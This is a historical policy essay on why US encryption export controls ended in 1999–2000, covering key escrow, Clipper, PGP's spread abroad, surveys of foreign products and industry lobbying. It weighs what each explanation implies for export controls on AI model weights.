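# Why US encryption export controls ended in 1999–2000, and what the answer implies for controls on AI models

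## What the encryption export controls were and how they ended

For about fifty years after the Second World War, the United States used export controls to slow the spread of encryption, the scrambling of information so that only someone with the right key can read it. An export control legally requires government permission to send a product, code or technical information abroad. No American statute restricted the use of encryption within the country, but a software company needed a license to sell a strong encryption product to a German engineering firm, and in the early 1990s the government refused most such requests. The Clinton administration dropped most of these restrictions between September 1999 and October 2000, after years of argument with software companies, cryptographers and privacy groups.

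The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts most of the country's signals intelligence (intelligence gathered by intercepting communications), wanted the controls so that it could keep reading foreign traffic. The FBI and local police wanted them so that they could keep reading suspects' messages and files with a court order. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how officials relied increasingly on the police argument as the decade went on, although most American interception targets other countries rather than criminals.

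### Keys, key length and key escrow

An encryption program combines a message with a key, which is a string of ones and zeros, to produce text that is unreadable without the key. Keys in the 1990s were usually 40 to 128 bits long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress updated in January 2001. In a secret-key system, the sender and recipient share one key. In a public-key system, each person has a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret, so strangers can write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the public-key idea in 1976, and internet commerce came to depend on it.

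If an encryption method has no hidden weakness, an eavesdropper can break it only by trying every key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, a little over a trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so breaking it takes 2^16, or 65,536, times the work. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in a month or so. The same machine would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit one. A government could use thousands of faster machines at once, so a rich agency could break 56-bit keys. It could not break 128-bit keys this way, because they take 2^72 times more work than 56-bit keys. "Strong encryption" in the debate therefore meant keys too long for governments to break by trying every one, in practice well above 56 bits.

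The figure of 56 bits recurs in this history because it was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data. IBM had earlier built a cipher with a 128-bit key. It reportedly settled on 56 bits for the standard after discussions with the NSA, and critics suspected at the time that the agency wanted a cipher it could still break.

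The government proposed key escrow to settle the argument over key length. A third party holds a copy of the key, which the authorities can obtain with a court order, so there is no need to limit the key's length. The term "key escrow" got a bad reputation in the mid-1990s, and officials began calling similar schemes "key recovery."

### Munitions and dual-use goods

American law had two systems for controlling exports, and much of the early fight was about which one should cover encryption. The State Department controlled munitions under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Act. Encryption had been almost entirely military in the 1940s and 1950s, and the government put it on the munitions list whatever its purpose. It stayed there long after banks and software companies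 became customers.

The difference was large for exporters. Munitions generally needed an individual license, which the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) defines as government approval for "each and every transaction". Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would wait to buy even a major system. The applicant also had to name the final customer, but a company that sold software through layers of resellers often didn't know who that was. Commerce could instead set broad rules by product type and destination.

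The two laws also differed on foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers outside the controlling country offered comparable products. Commerce had to weigh it, on the reasoning that a ban achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. State did not have to, and could refuse a license for a munitions export it judged unwise even when the buyer could clearly get equivalent equipment from another supplier. State took advice from the NSA when deciding whether to classify an item as a munition, and exporters could not ask a court to review that decision.

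Besides physical shipments, "export" included posting encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could reach. It could also include explaining technical details to a foreign citizen at a conference inside the United States.

### Concessions with conditions, 1992 to 1998

The first general concession came in 1992, when the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. Such products could usually move to Commerce's lighter rules. Diffie and Landau doubt that the deal pleased anyone. A month of protection is useless for a company's product plans or personnel records. But even weak encryption could hurt the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to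 record. Encryption marks a message as interesting when it is rare, but once many messages are encrypted, the equipment can no longer sort them and the recordings pile up.

On 16 April 1993 the White House tried a different approach, a voluntary program built around a microchip for telephones called the Clipper chip (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993). *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a study for the think tank New America, explains how the chip worked. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury, so that neither could listen in alone. With every call the chip also sent a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which officials with both halves could use to work out how to decrypt the conversation.

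Clipper's encryption was strong. It used an 80-bit key, and a panel of outside experts estimated that it would take 36 years for breaking it to cost as little as breaking DES did then. That figure follows from the key's 24 extra bits if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months. People objected to the government having a copy of the key, and only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favorable. The government still made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994, but few people bought the chip. Within months of the standard's adoption, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could disable the field that gave the government access by brute force and keep the encryption, so officials could not decrypt the messages.

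After Clipper, the administration tied escrow to exports. In the *Statement of the Vice President* (1 October 1996), Al Gore offered companies permission to export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. The licenses would last six months, and the government would renew them only for companies that met agreed milestones. After two years, it would again forbid the export of 56-bit products without key recovery. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length.

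Gore also promised that commercial encryption would cease to be a munition, and Clinton's executive order of 15 November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), carried this out. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1996), dated 30 December, removed all encryption except specifically military cryptography from the munitions list. On paper, exporters had won the Commerce Department's lighter regime, but the order withheld parts of it. It exempted encryption from the foreign availability provisions, so Commerce could consider rival foreign products but did not have to. It also gave the Justice Department, which represents the FBI, a vote on export decisions. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce, and Diffie and Landau report a feeling at the time that the form had changed more than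 the substance.

The key recovery condition did not last its two years. Commerce had already exempted products for financial transactions in May 1997. More than 60 companies had filed key recovery plans by 16 September 1998, when the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped the requirement. Companies could now export 56-bit products, after a single technical review, to anyone outside seven states that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive products with keys of any length, as could insurers, hospitals and online merchants in about 45 countries. Commerce published the matching rule on 31 December 1998. By then many customers had come to expect 128 bits, but American suppliers still could not sell that to companies or individuals abroad outside these groups unless the product had key recovery.

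### The withdrawal, 1999 to 2000

On 16 September 1999, the administration stopped using key length to decide which encryption companies could export. Under the policy in the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost anywhere, and retail products to any buyer, in each case after a technical review. The administration also dropped the lists of favored industries and countries. The White House promised regulations by 15 December, but companies and privacy groups objected to the draft, and Commerce expanded what it allowed before the rule took effect on 14 January 2000.

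That rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), sorted exports by product and by buyer. For destinations other than the seven barred states (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria), the main terms were these:

| Product, at any key length | Private buyers abroad | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products, such as web browsers and ordinary operating systems | Allowed after a technical review | Allowed after a technical review |
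| Other products, such as high-end network routers | Allowed after a technical review | License required |
| Source code open to the public | Allowed on notice to the Bureau | Allowed on notice to the Bureau |

Source code is a program in the form that programmers write and read. For source code that anyone could download, the Bureau asked only for an e-mail with the web address or a copy of the code, which it expected to take five minutes. Its officials also accepted that someone who posted code publicly would not be guilty of a knowing illegal export merely because a person in a barred country downloaded it.

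The government kept substantial controls on everything else. Before selling a product, an exporter had to submit it for review with a description of its algorithms, key lengths and how it processed data before and after encryption. A copy of the submission went to an address at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. If the Bureau raised no objection within 30 days, the company could ship to private customers. Twice a year the company had to report many of its sales, sometimes with the recipients' names and addresses, though the Bureau waived this for free downloads, financial products and retail sales to individual consumers.

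The limits on government buyers were narrower than they sound, because the definition of a government buyer excluded telephone companies, banks, schools and most state-owned businesses. The remaining limits and the exclusion of large network equipment from the retail category suited the NSA's interests. Diffie and Landau observe that national communication systems are the main target of American communications intelligence, and call the rules "a clever compromise" between business and the intelligence agencies.

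The last step came after the European Union announced in June 2000 that encryption could be exported freely among its members and to close trading partners. The Bureau had promised in January to respond if this happened. On 17 July, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced looser rules for exports to the 15 members of the Union and eight other countries: Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. The Department of Commerce (2000) put the change into force on 19 October. For these 23 countries, it abolished the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers. A company could ship as soon as it had sent in its paperwork. Sales of non-retail products to governments outside these countries still needed a license.

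### Two meanings of "defeated"

People often say that the encryption controls were defeated. They may mean that the government withdrew the controls, or that the controls stopped working, so that the people the United States wanted to keep strong encryption from had it anyway. The withdrawal is a matter of record, with the qualifications just given. It is harder to establish whether the controls had stopped working, and the withdrawal alone does not show that they had.

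A government can drop a control that still works because its drawbacks have grown too great, and it can keep a control even when foreign buyers can get comparable products elsewhere. Clinton's order of November 1996 kept the encryption controls on the grounds that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. The administration had thus acknowledged in writing that such products might be available almost three years before it relaxed the controls. If foreign availability explains the change of 1999, either it had increased greatly by then or something had made it matter more.

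A control works, or is enforceable, to the extent that it keeps the controlled thing from its intended targets. The encryption controls had very different kinds of targets, and could succeed against some while failing against others.

Determined individuals were the hardest to stop. A drug trafficker, spy or privacy enthusiast needed only one copy of a strong encryption program, and free ones such as Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) were circulating abroad from the early 1990s. Foreign suppliers were a separate problem, because US law could keep American products and help from a Swiss software company but could not forbid it to write its own encryption software. For that, Washington needed the cooperation of other governments.

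The default strength of encryption in mass-market products, meaning software or hardware sold widely to ordinary buyers, was far easier to control. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or e-mail program. A modest number of American companies made much of that software, and they were easy to find, had lawyers and stood to lose a great deal by breaking the rules. Diffie and Landau explain why the export rules affected these companies so strongly. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security works properly only when engineers build it in from the start, and making a second, stronger version for Americans cost money and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere, so the controls also limited the strength of encryption inside the United States, where the government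 had no power to limit it directly.

In testimony to Congress that Kehl and colleagues quote, Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in the products they bought. He meant this as proof that the policy had failed, and to a police force worried about organized crime it does look like failure. But for an agency that sifts large volumes of ordinary foreign traffic, the lack of strong encryption in the products people bought meant the control was working.

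### Four explanations, and why they matter for AI

The day after the White House announcement, McCullagh (1999) asked in the Wired News article *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* why the administration had caved after warning Congress about encryption for most of a decade. There are four main answers.

- The code could not be contained: it was already abroad, anyone could copy it, and the internet and free software made the controls less enforceable every year.
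- Industry was losing sales, and it lobbied until Congress was close to passing bills, known as SAFE, that would have taken the decision out of the administration's hands.
- The courts were starting to treat code as speech, notably in the case of Daniel Bernstein, and might have struck the licensing rules down as a prior restraint, a requirement of government permission before publishing.
- The harm was too modest to justify the cost, because what spies and police stood to lose no longer outweighed what everyone else stood to gain from secure communications.

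These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about controls on AI models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the encryption controls fell because nobody could stop the code from leaving the country, similar controls on weights may fail too, because a more dangerous model is no harder to copy. If they fell because the harm was modest, a graver danger could change the result, and a government might accept heavy costs and some leakage to keep a dangerous model out of most people's hands.

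If sales and lobbying ended the encryption controls, the relevant questions for AI would be how much AI companies stand to lose abroad and how much influence they have in Congress, neither of which necessarily reflects the danger. If the legal challenges ended them, much would depend on whether judges regard a file of weights as a form of expression, given that no one can read it as prose or even as a program.

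## The case that the code could not be contained

By the early 1990s, anyone who wanted to write a strong encryption program could find the mathematics in a university library. Copying a finished program cost almost nothing, and people could send it abroad over a telephone line. Some people think this is why the controls ended. They argue that the US government was licensing the sale of something foreigners could already download or write for themselves.

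Two witnesses made this argument to a House subcommittee on 12 October 1993. Philip Zimmermann, the software engineer who wrote PGP, said in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993) that he had written it from the open literature and that it "could have popped up anywhere". Stephen Walker, a former NSA and Pentagon official, ran the security company Trusted Information Systems and spoke for the Software Publishers Association, the trade body for personal computer software. He pointed out in *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker* (1993) that the government had intended DES for hardware only, yet software versions had quickly spread around the world. Software piracy was already a multibillion-dollar problem, and encryption programs could leave the country in the same ways as pirated software, by modem or in a suitcase. He also predicted that the government would keep losing its ability to read its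 adversaries' messages even if it outlawed encryption at home. If he was right, better drafting or tougher enforcement would not have saved the controls.

Walker's company had its own example of foreigners writing the code themselves. It sold an e-mail encryption program, built to a published international standard, that interested the British Ministry of Defence. The program used DES and RSA, so the company could not export it even to the ministry. Its London office therefore hired British scientists to write a second version from the same specifications, using DES and RSA code already available in Britain. Walker thought the company could then legally import the British version into the United States. But he also said the ministry could have had the American program running years earlier, so the control had at least delayed a friendly government.

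### How PGP left the country

In 1991, a crime bill before the Senate included a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before any such rule became law, so he wrote PGP in a hurry and missed five mortgage payments while finishing it.

Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he sent PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service used by political activists around the world, among others. Kelly Goen put it on many American bulletin boards and in a source code group on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advice to readers and had little effect on how Usenet passed messages along, though Zimmermann believed it controlled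 where the posting went. PGP soon turned up in London and Moscow, according to Reason's *Code Blues*.

Programmers abroad then began to improve it. In September 1992 Zimmermann and a team of volunteers from several countries released PGP 2.0, which ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten foreign languages. Later versions encrypted the message itself with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. By November 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original code remained, according to his *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995). Many of the people who had replaced it lived where American export law could not easily reach them. But Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0, lived in the United States, and Zimmermann left him out of the preface's acknowledgments for fear that he would be prosecuted.

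It is less clear how easily others could have done the same without PGP. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann recalls that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried PGP's source code would teach many people how to write strong public-key software. This account is secondhand and from memory, but it suggests that the NSA still thought the skill was scarce in 1991. If it was scarce, PGP helped spread knowledge that few people had, and no later enforcement could reverse that.

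### The investigation and the book

In February 1993 a Customs investigator from San Jose telephoned Zimmermann to ask how PGP had left the country. According to the note he circulated that day, *PGP Customs investigation* (1993), he replied that he had not exported it, but that software on American internet sites could leak abroad. The State Department later ruled that PGP was not exportable, and Customs told him that this ruling had moved the case to a federal grand jury. On 14 September ViaCrypt, a Phoenix company about to sell a commercial version, received a subpoena from the grand jury for all records of PGP's international distribution since June 1991. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993), Zimmermann told supporters that he was the principal target.

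Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, explained in *Dubois' correspondence* that the maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a million-dollar fine. He told the Wall Street Journal that Zimmermann could face charges carrying up to 51 months. The newspaper's article, Bulkeley's *Cipher Probe* (1994), also reported that rebels in Burma and human rights workers in Central America were using PGP. In Sacramento, police could not read a convicted pedophile's computer diary because it was encrypted with PGP. The investigation made PGP better known, and Zimmermann later credited Customs with helping to make it popular.

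Bulkeley also describes a patent claim that was a more successful obstacle to PGP. RSA Data Security said that the program used one of its patents without permission, and sent letters asserting its rights to anyone it caught using it. As a result, few companies used PGP, and many universities and commercial online services kept it off their computers. Institutions with lawyers and a known address generally heeded such letters, although individuals could ignore them.

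While the grand jury was still at work, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The State Department had already allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained encryption code. Zimmermann reasoned that banning a book from any library or bookshop would be politically difficult, and he applied for the same treatment. The State Department had not yet ruled when the book came out, so it carried a warning that it might not be exportable, but distributors sold it abroad anyway. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (September 1995) describes how a mathematician at the University of Bremen rebuilt the program from a bought copy. The mathematician was still trying to find out whether German law allowed publication of the result.

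On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors told Dubois that they would not charge Zimmermann. They publicly declined to prosecute anyone over the June 1991 posting and refused to say why. They also warned against reading the decision as a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

Others have offered reasons why Zimmermann was not prosecuted. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested that he might not have broken the law. Or the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau point to the MIT Press book, which the government never challenged. Arnold Reinhold, a writer of popular guides to the internet, thought that investigators could not establish who had sent the program abroad. Only Reinhold's explanation is about containment. When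 thousands of people can copy a file, the authorities may never identify who sent it abroad. But prosecutors did have suspects, since Dubois also revealed that a second person had been under investigation. The outcome shows that the government had trouble punishing a leak, or did not want to try, and it is weak evidence about why the rules changed nearly four years later.

Dubois warned that exporting encryption software remained illegal, and PGP's supporters kept exporting its code on paper. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, and activists took a set to Norway for scanning. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). They finished the last damaged pages at a Dutch hackers' festival and uploaded the result.

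Foreigners willing to break the law did not have to wait for the scanning. MIT's download page tried to block visitors from abroad, but a copy had appeared on a Dutch server before the scanning was done, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. The legal route also became easier. Two people did all the scanning and proofreading for version 5.5, according to a January 1998 message by Camphausen, *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*. For PGP, then, obeying the law took foreigners a summer of volunteer work in 1997 and much less the next time, and the law barely hindered those who ignored it.

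### Counting foreign products

The administration maintained that the controls cost American firms no sales because there were no competing foreign products. One free program was not enough to disprove this. In the spring of 1993, the Software Publishers Association paid for a study of whether foreign companies could buy the kinds of encryption products that American firms could not export.

Its researchers searched product literature, trade journals and industry surveys, and asked association members, cryptographers and internet users for leads. They covered products that encrypted text, files or data, but not voice or fax. At least two people checked each product's literature when it was available, and the researchers telephoned sellers when technical details were unclear. *SPA Renews Call for Liberalizing Export Controls* (Software Publishers Association, 1993) reported the first results,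 which were 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. The foreign count was provisional, since the researchers had details for only 80 of those products, 48 of which used DES, and had yet to investigate the other 63.

The search for foreign encryption products continued for years. In June 1999, George Washington University published an update by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. It relied mainly on web searches, but also drew on trade guides and appeals to about ten mailing lists and newsgroups.

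| Date of count | Foreign products | Countries | Encryption found |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | 18 | 48 used DES, out of 80 examined |
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 123 used DES |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | Not broken down in the 1999 report |
| June 1999 | 805 | 35 | At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES |

The jump from 143 to 264 in four months mostly reflects more searching, because foreign companies did not launch 121 products in one summer. Some of the later growth must have the same cause. The 1999 team concentrated on finding new products and rechecked only some old entries, so the total may include products no longer sold.

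The people who paid for and carried out both counts wanted looser rules. Walker's company had products that the controls affected. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition campaigning against the restrictions, paid for part of the 1999 report. Two of the people who wrote it worked at the security research division of Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company in the late 1990s (Fisher 2003, *A New Era for PGP*). The main investigators had also worked on the earlier survey, so the second count extends the first and does not independently confirm it. Still, both lists named the products and their makers, so a skeptical official could have checked them. After Commerce and NSA officials met the researchers in July 1993, Walker had the impression that they accepted the method.

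Those officials disputed the importance of the total. Later that month a government representative said that the existence of foreign products was not enough and that the researchers needed to measure their effect on the market. Walker objected that in similar cases the Commerce Department asked only whether foreign products existed. Both had a point. A determined buyer needs only one foreign supplier, but the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how many people use their products, because a program with ten customers counts the same as one with ten million. In November 1993 the association was still appealing for statistics on lost sales, in a notice circulated as *Need Statistics on Lost Crypto Sales* (Boolootian, 1993).

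Quality is harder to judge. Walker's team ordered file encryption programs from Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, received them within days and found that those using DES were first-rate. But the team ordered from the United States, so the quick deliveries are weak evidence of what a buyer in Tehran could get. When the team tried to order a British program through its distributor in Bahrain, the distributor said he could not sell outside his area.

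DES keys were also only 56 bits long. At the same hearing, Zimmermann described a Canadian researcher's design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. The 1993 figures therefore show that foreign companies were selling what American companies wanted to sell, but they do not show that the foreign companies' customers were safe from the NSA.

By 1999 at least 167 products, about a fifth of the total, used ciphers such as Triple DES and IDEA, whose keys were far too long to break by trial. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded many of the products and judged foreign and American quality to be comparable on average, but their discussion of quality describes no tests. They also quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed and that customers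 could not tell. The NSA had an interest in that finding too, but it is still a problem for any count based on labels, because a product labeled with a strong cipher can still generate weak keys.

### Software without a manufacturer

Export licensing is based on the assumption that there is a company to license and to punish if it breaks the rules. Diffie and Landau argue that open-source software, whose programmers publish the source code for others to use and change, undermined this assumption in the second half of the 1990s. Until then, mostly hobbyists, researchers and a few committed advocates had worked this way, but businesses began to adopt open-source operating systems because they were reliable and easy to modify. Scattered groups of volunteers wrote much of this software, and no single company was responsible for it.

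The difference matters most when a product leaves the United States with weak encryption or none. Companies usually sell a program only in the form that computers run and keep the source code secret, so a foreign engineer who wants to strengthen it has to build something around it. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company in the 1999 survey, did this with its WebSecure product, which sent traffic from exported browsers limited to 40-bit encryption through separate software with 128-bit encryption. With an open-source program, the engineer can edit the code directly. An American group could legally publish an operating system with no encryption, and programmers in Finland or Australia could add strong encryption and offer the complete system worldwide, without anyone exporting encryption from the United States.

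American companies could use the same division of labor. C2Net Software, a Californian firm, set up a development team abroad to write its encryption, so it never had to export the strong version from the United States. Any company that could afford to build a second team abroad had the same option.

Some publishers of open-source encryption in the United States ignored the rules. Diffie and Landau report that compliance was low and that the government's legal basis, which the courts were then considering, was doubtful. They do not rely on a count of how many people were using encryption added in this way, so they make a stronger case for what had become possible than for how common it was.

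The January 2000 rule gives some support to this part of the argument. It freed published source code almost entirely but kept the review of finished products, so the government gave up the most where controls were hardest to enforce. But the government also kept requiring licenses for sales of high-end network equipment to foreign governments, which it would have had little reason to do if officials had believed that nothing could be contained.

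### From leaks to futility

In *Strong Cryptography*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute dated the day after the White House announcement, Reinhold (1999) argues that strong encryption was already available to the public and to the "bad guys", so there was no need to settle how much privacy should weigh against police work. Many people on this side of the debate had reached the same conclusion. Drug cartels that could bribe judges and run private airlines, he reasons, would hardly go without software that anyone could download. As proof he printed a list of websites, but the list is mixed and includes the home page of a T-shirt and a bibliography of quantum cryptography.

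This argument is valid however dangerous encryption is, and it would apply equally to a far more dangerous technology. A control's benefit is the harm it prevents, which depends on how much harm would otherwise occur and what share of it the control stops. If the control stops none of it, there is no benefit, and any drawback is enough to make the control not worth having.

However, this argument works only if the share is zero or close to it. Otherwise, the size of the danger still matters. The argument's own supporters supply evidence that the share was higher. Reinhold, for example, complains that export restrictions discouraged companies from building encryption into operating systems and computer chips.

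The timing is an even bigger problem for this explanation. PGP was abroad in 1991 and the first survey appeared in 1993, but the administration kept most of its restrictions until September 1999. The growth of the internet and open-source software may have made the leaks worse in the meantime, but officials kept the controls for most of a decade while knowing that strong code was already abroad.

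## The case that lost sales and industry lobbying decided it

When PGP leaked abroad in 1991, almost nobody was selling goods over the internet. By 1999 the web was a marketplace that depended on encryption, and American companies made much of the software behind it. The controls had become far more expensive for those companies, which may explain why officials gave way after putting up with leaks for years. On this view, the controls ended because a rich, fast-growing industry was losing sales to foreign suppliers and had learned to lobby Washington effectively, and the spread of strong encryption abroad would not have ended them by itself.

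### Why a missing feature could cost the whole sale

Diffie and Landau point out that an export ban in 1950 cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers. By the 1990s computer companies depended on foreign sales. Most foreign buyers wanted a secure e-mail program, database or online banking system rather than encryption itself, so a company that could offer only weak encryption abroad could lose the sale of the entire product.

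A subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advises the White House on trade, began studying the encryption rules in April 1997. In its findings of 18 September 1998, it called the commercial impact "palpable". Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the key escrow policy failed, quote the subcommittee's explanation that for many business customers, encryption was "a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker".

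Companies could sell a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. Kehl and colleagues note that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus did this by weakening or removing the encryption in their foreign versions. The second version added expense, and it had to work with the first, since an office in Chicago might need to exchange files with one in Frankfurt.

Other companies got their encryption from abroad. *Where the United States Goes the World Will Follow—Won't It?* (1999), an article in the Houston Journal of International Law, describes how Sun Microsystems imported Russian software with 128-bit encryption and sold it under Sun's name. In March 1998 Network Associates, which by then owned PGP, arranged for a Swiss company to write a version from the published book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. The export council's subcommittee found that many American software companies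 were making similar arrangements. It thought the controls had helped build up encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

These deals are mixed evidence. They saved some sales, so the losses were smaller than they would otherwise have been, but they also gave foreign firms work and expertise, which would make later customers easier to lose.

Clear cases of foreign companies that grew because of the controls are hard to find. Stanford University's *Economic Risks*, a web page on export policy, cites the German firm Brokat, which sold strong encryption for online banking when American companies could not supply it to German customers. The page credits the controls for Brokat's rise, but its only evidence is a boast on Brokat's own website. Brokat was a competitor, but it might also have done well if American companies had been free to export.

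### The $35 billion to $96 billion estimate

The most widely quoted forecast came from *Finding the Key*, a study that Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton wrote for the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, in April 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), they concluded that the American economy would lose a total of $35 billion to $96 billion from 1998 through 2002 if the administration kept its policy.

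Lost sales of encryption products made up only part of the estimate. Olbeter and Hamilton also counted slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings that businesses would miss by staying off the internet, and knock-on effects across the economy. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, relayed a San Jose Mercury News example of a company that might keep paying for an expensive network because it did not think a cheaper one was secure. Olbeter said the estimate was the first systematic calculation by anyone outside the high-tech industry.

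There is good reason to distrust the total. The Commerce Department and the NSA had put worldwide sales of encryption hardware and software at $1.8 billion in 1996. The institute's low estimate of losses, $7 billion a year, is nearly four times that figure, and its high estimate is more than ten times. Even if the market was growing very fast, a large share of the estimated loss must have come from the indirect effects, which are much harder to estimate than sales.

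Most of the forecast loss also lay several years ahead. *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a paper from the free-market campaign group FreedomWorks, cites the institute's estimate that the policy would cost consumers between $2.8 billion and $9.8 billion in 1999. If that is the same measure, and 1998 was no worse than 1999, a 1999 loss at the low end would mean that losses over the next three years had to average about three and a half times as much just to reach $35 billion. The new rules took effect in January 2000, so nobody could check the forecast for those three years.

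Journalists were skeptical at the time. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, circulated an item by his colleague Jonathan Gregg, who asked whether the study was just "someone's best guesses". Gregg cited a much lower estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, which said mandatory key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. Comparing that estimate with the $96 billion is unfair, because the $96 billion excluded the cost of an escrow system. But Olbeter and Hamilton also estimated the cost of escrow, which raised their highest total to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion is nearly $9 billion a year, more than four times the Budget Office's highest figure.

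Lost export sales also usually overstate the loss to the country. If an American company cannot sell a program in Germany, its programmers can usually do other useful work, so the economy loses only the difference in value. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explains that the cost of export controls is therefore usually a fraction of the lost sales. It reports estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion in recent years for US export controls in general, although some analysts put the cost higher. The institute's high figure for encryption alone averages $19 billion a year.

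A government forecast is better evidence that the controls were hurting sales. Kehl and colleagues report that in 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA predicted export sales "could increase significantly", in some cases by orders of magnitude, if companies could sell stronger algorithms. The NSA wanted to keep the controls and had no reason to exaggerate their cost. But a company with tiny foreign sales can multiply them many times without earning much, so this prediction does little to support a figure in the tens of billions.

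The size of the national loss probably mattered less to the companies than to economists. A software company will lobby to protect its own sales even if losing them would barely affect the wider economy.

### Microsoft, RSA and their allies

Microsoft dominated the lobbying. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the company worked mostly through trade associations that it controlled in practice, and that it also backed civil liberties groups. Microsoft presented the issue as one of national economic interest. It argued that American firms had reached the market first but would lose their lead if foreign competitors could offer better security.

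RSA Data Security was a natural ally because its business was encryption. It became Microsoft's partner in 1991, and shortly afterwards its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, spent a day with Bill Gates planning how to bring down the export rules. Gates also directed Bidzos to lobbyists with good access to Clinton's inner circle. By the middle of the decade, Bidzos was also calling on the lobbyists of RSA's customers, since the customers' foreign sales depended on the same rules.

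Bidzos recalls making the case to Clinton at a Democratic fundraiser in California in late 1997. By his account, Clinton told him "I think you have the better argument", but added that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Clinton had good reason to be agreeable at a fundraiser, and Bidzos was recalling the conversation more than 20 years later. But if he is right, industry had convinced the president almost two years before the policy changed, and that was not enough to overcome the agencies' objections.

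The campaign broadened on 4 March 1998, when more than 100 companies and organizations launched Americans for Computer Privacy, the coalition that later helped pay for the 1999 count of foreign products. Its members included America Online and Microsoft, but also the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America. The last two made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a few software companies protecting their own interests.

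Baker thought this combination made the campaign so strong. He doubted that privacy groups and academics would have won alone, but said that Silicon Valley and the privacy movement together usually win. The companies had money and could talk about jobs, while the privacy groups could talk about principle.

### The key-recovery alliance

Industry could also resist more quietly, by leaving key recovery out of its products. Gore's offer of October 1996 depended on companies building it into their later products, which the government could not write itself.

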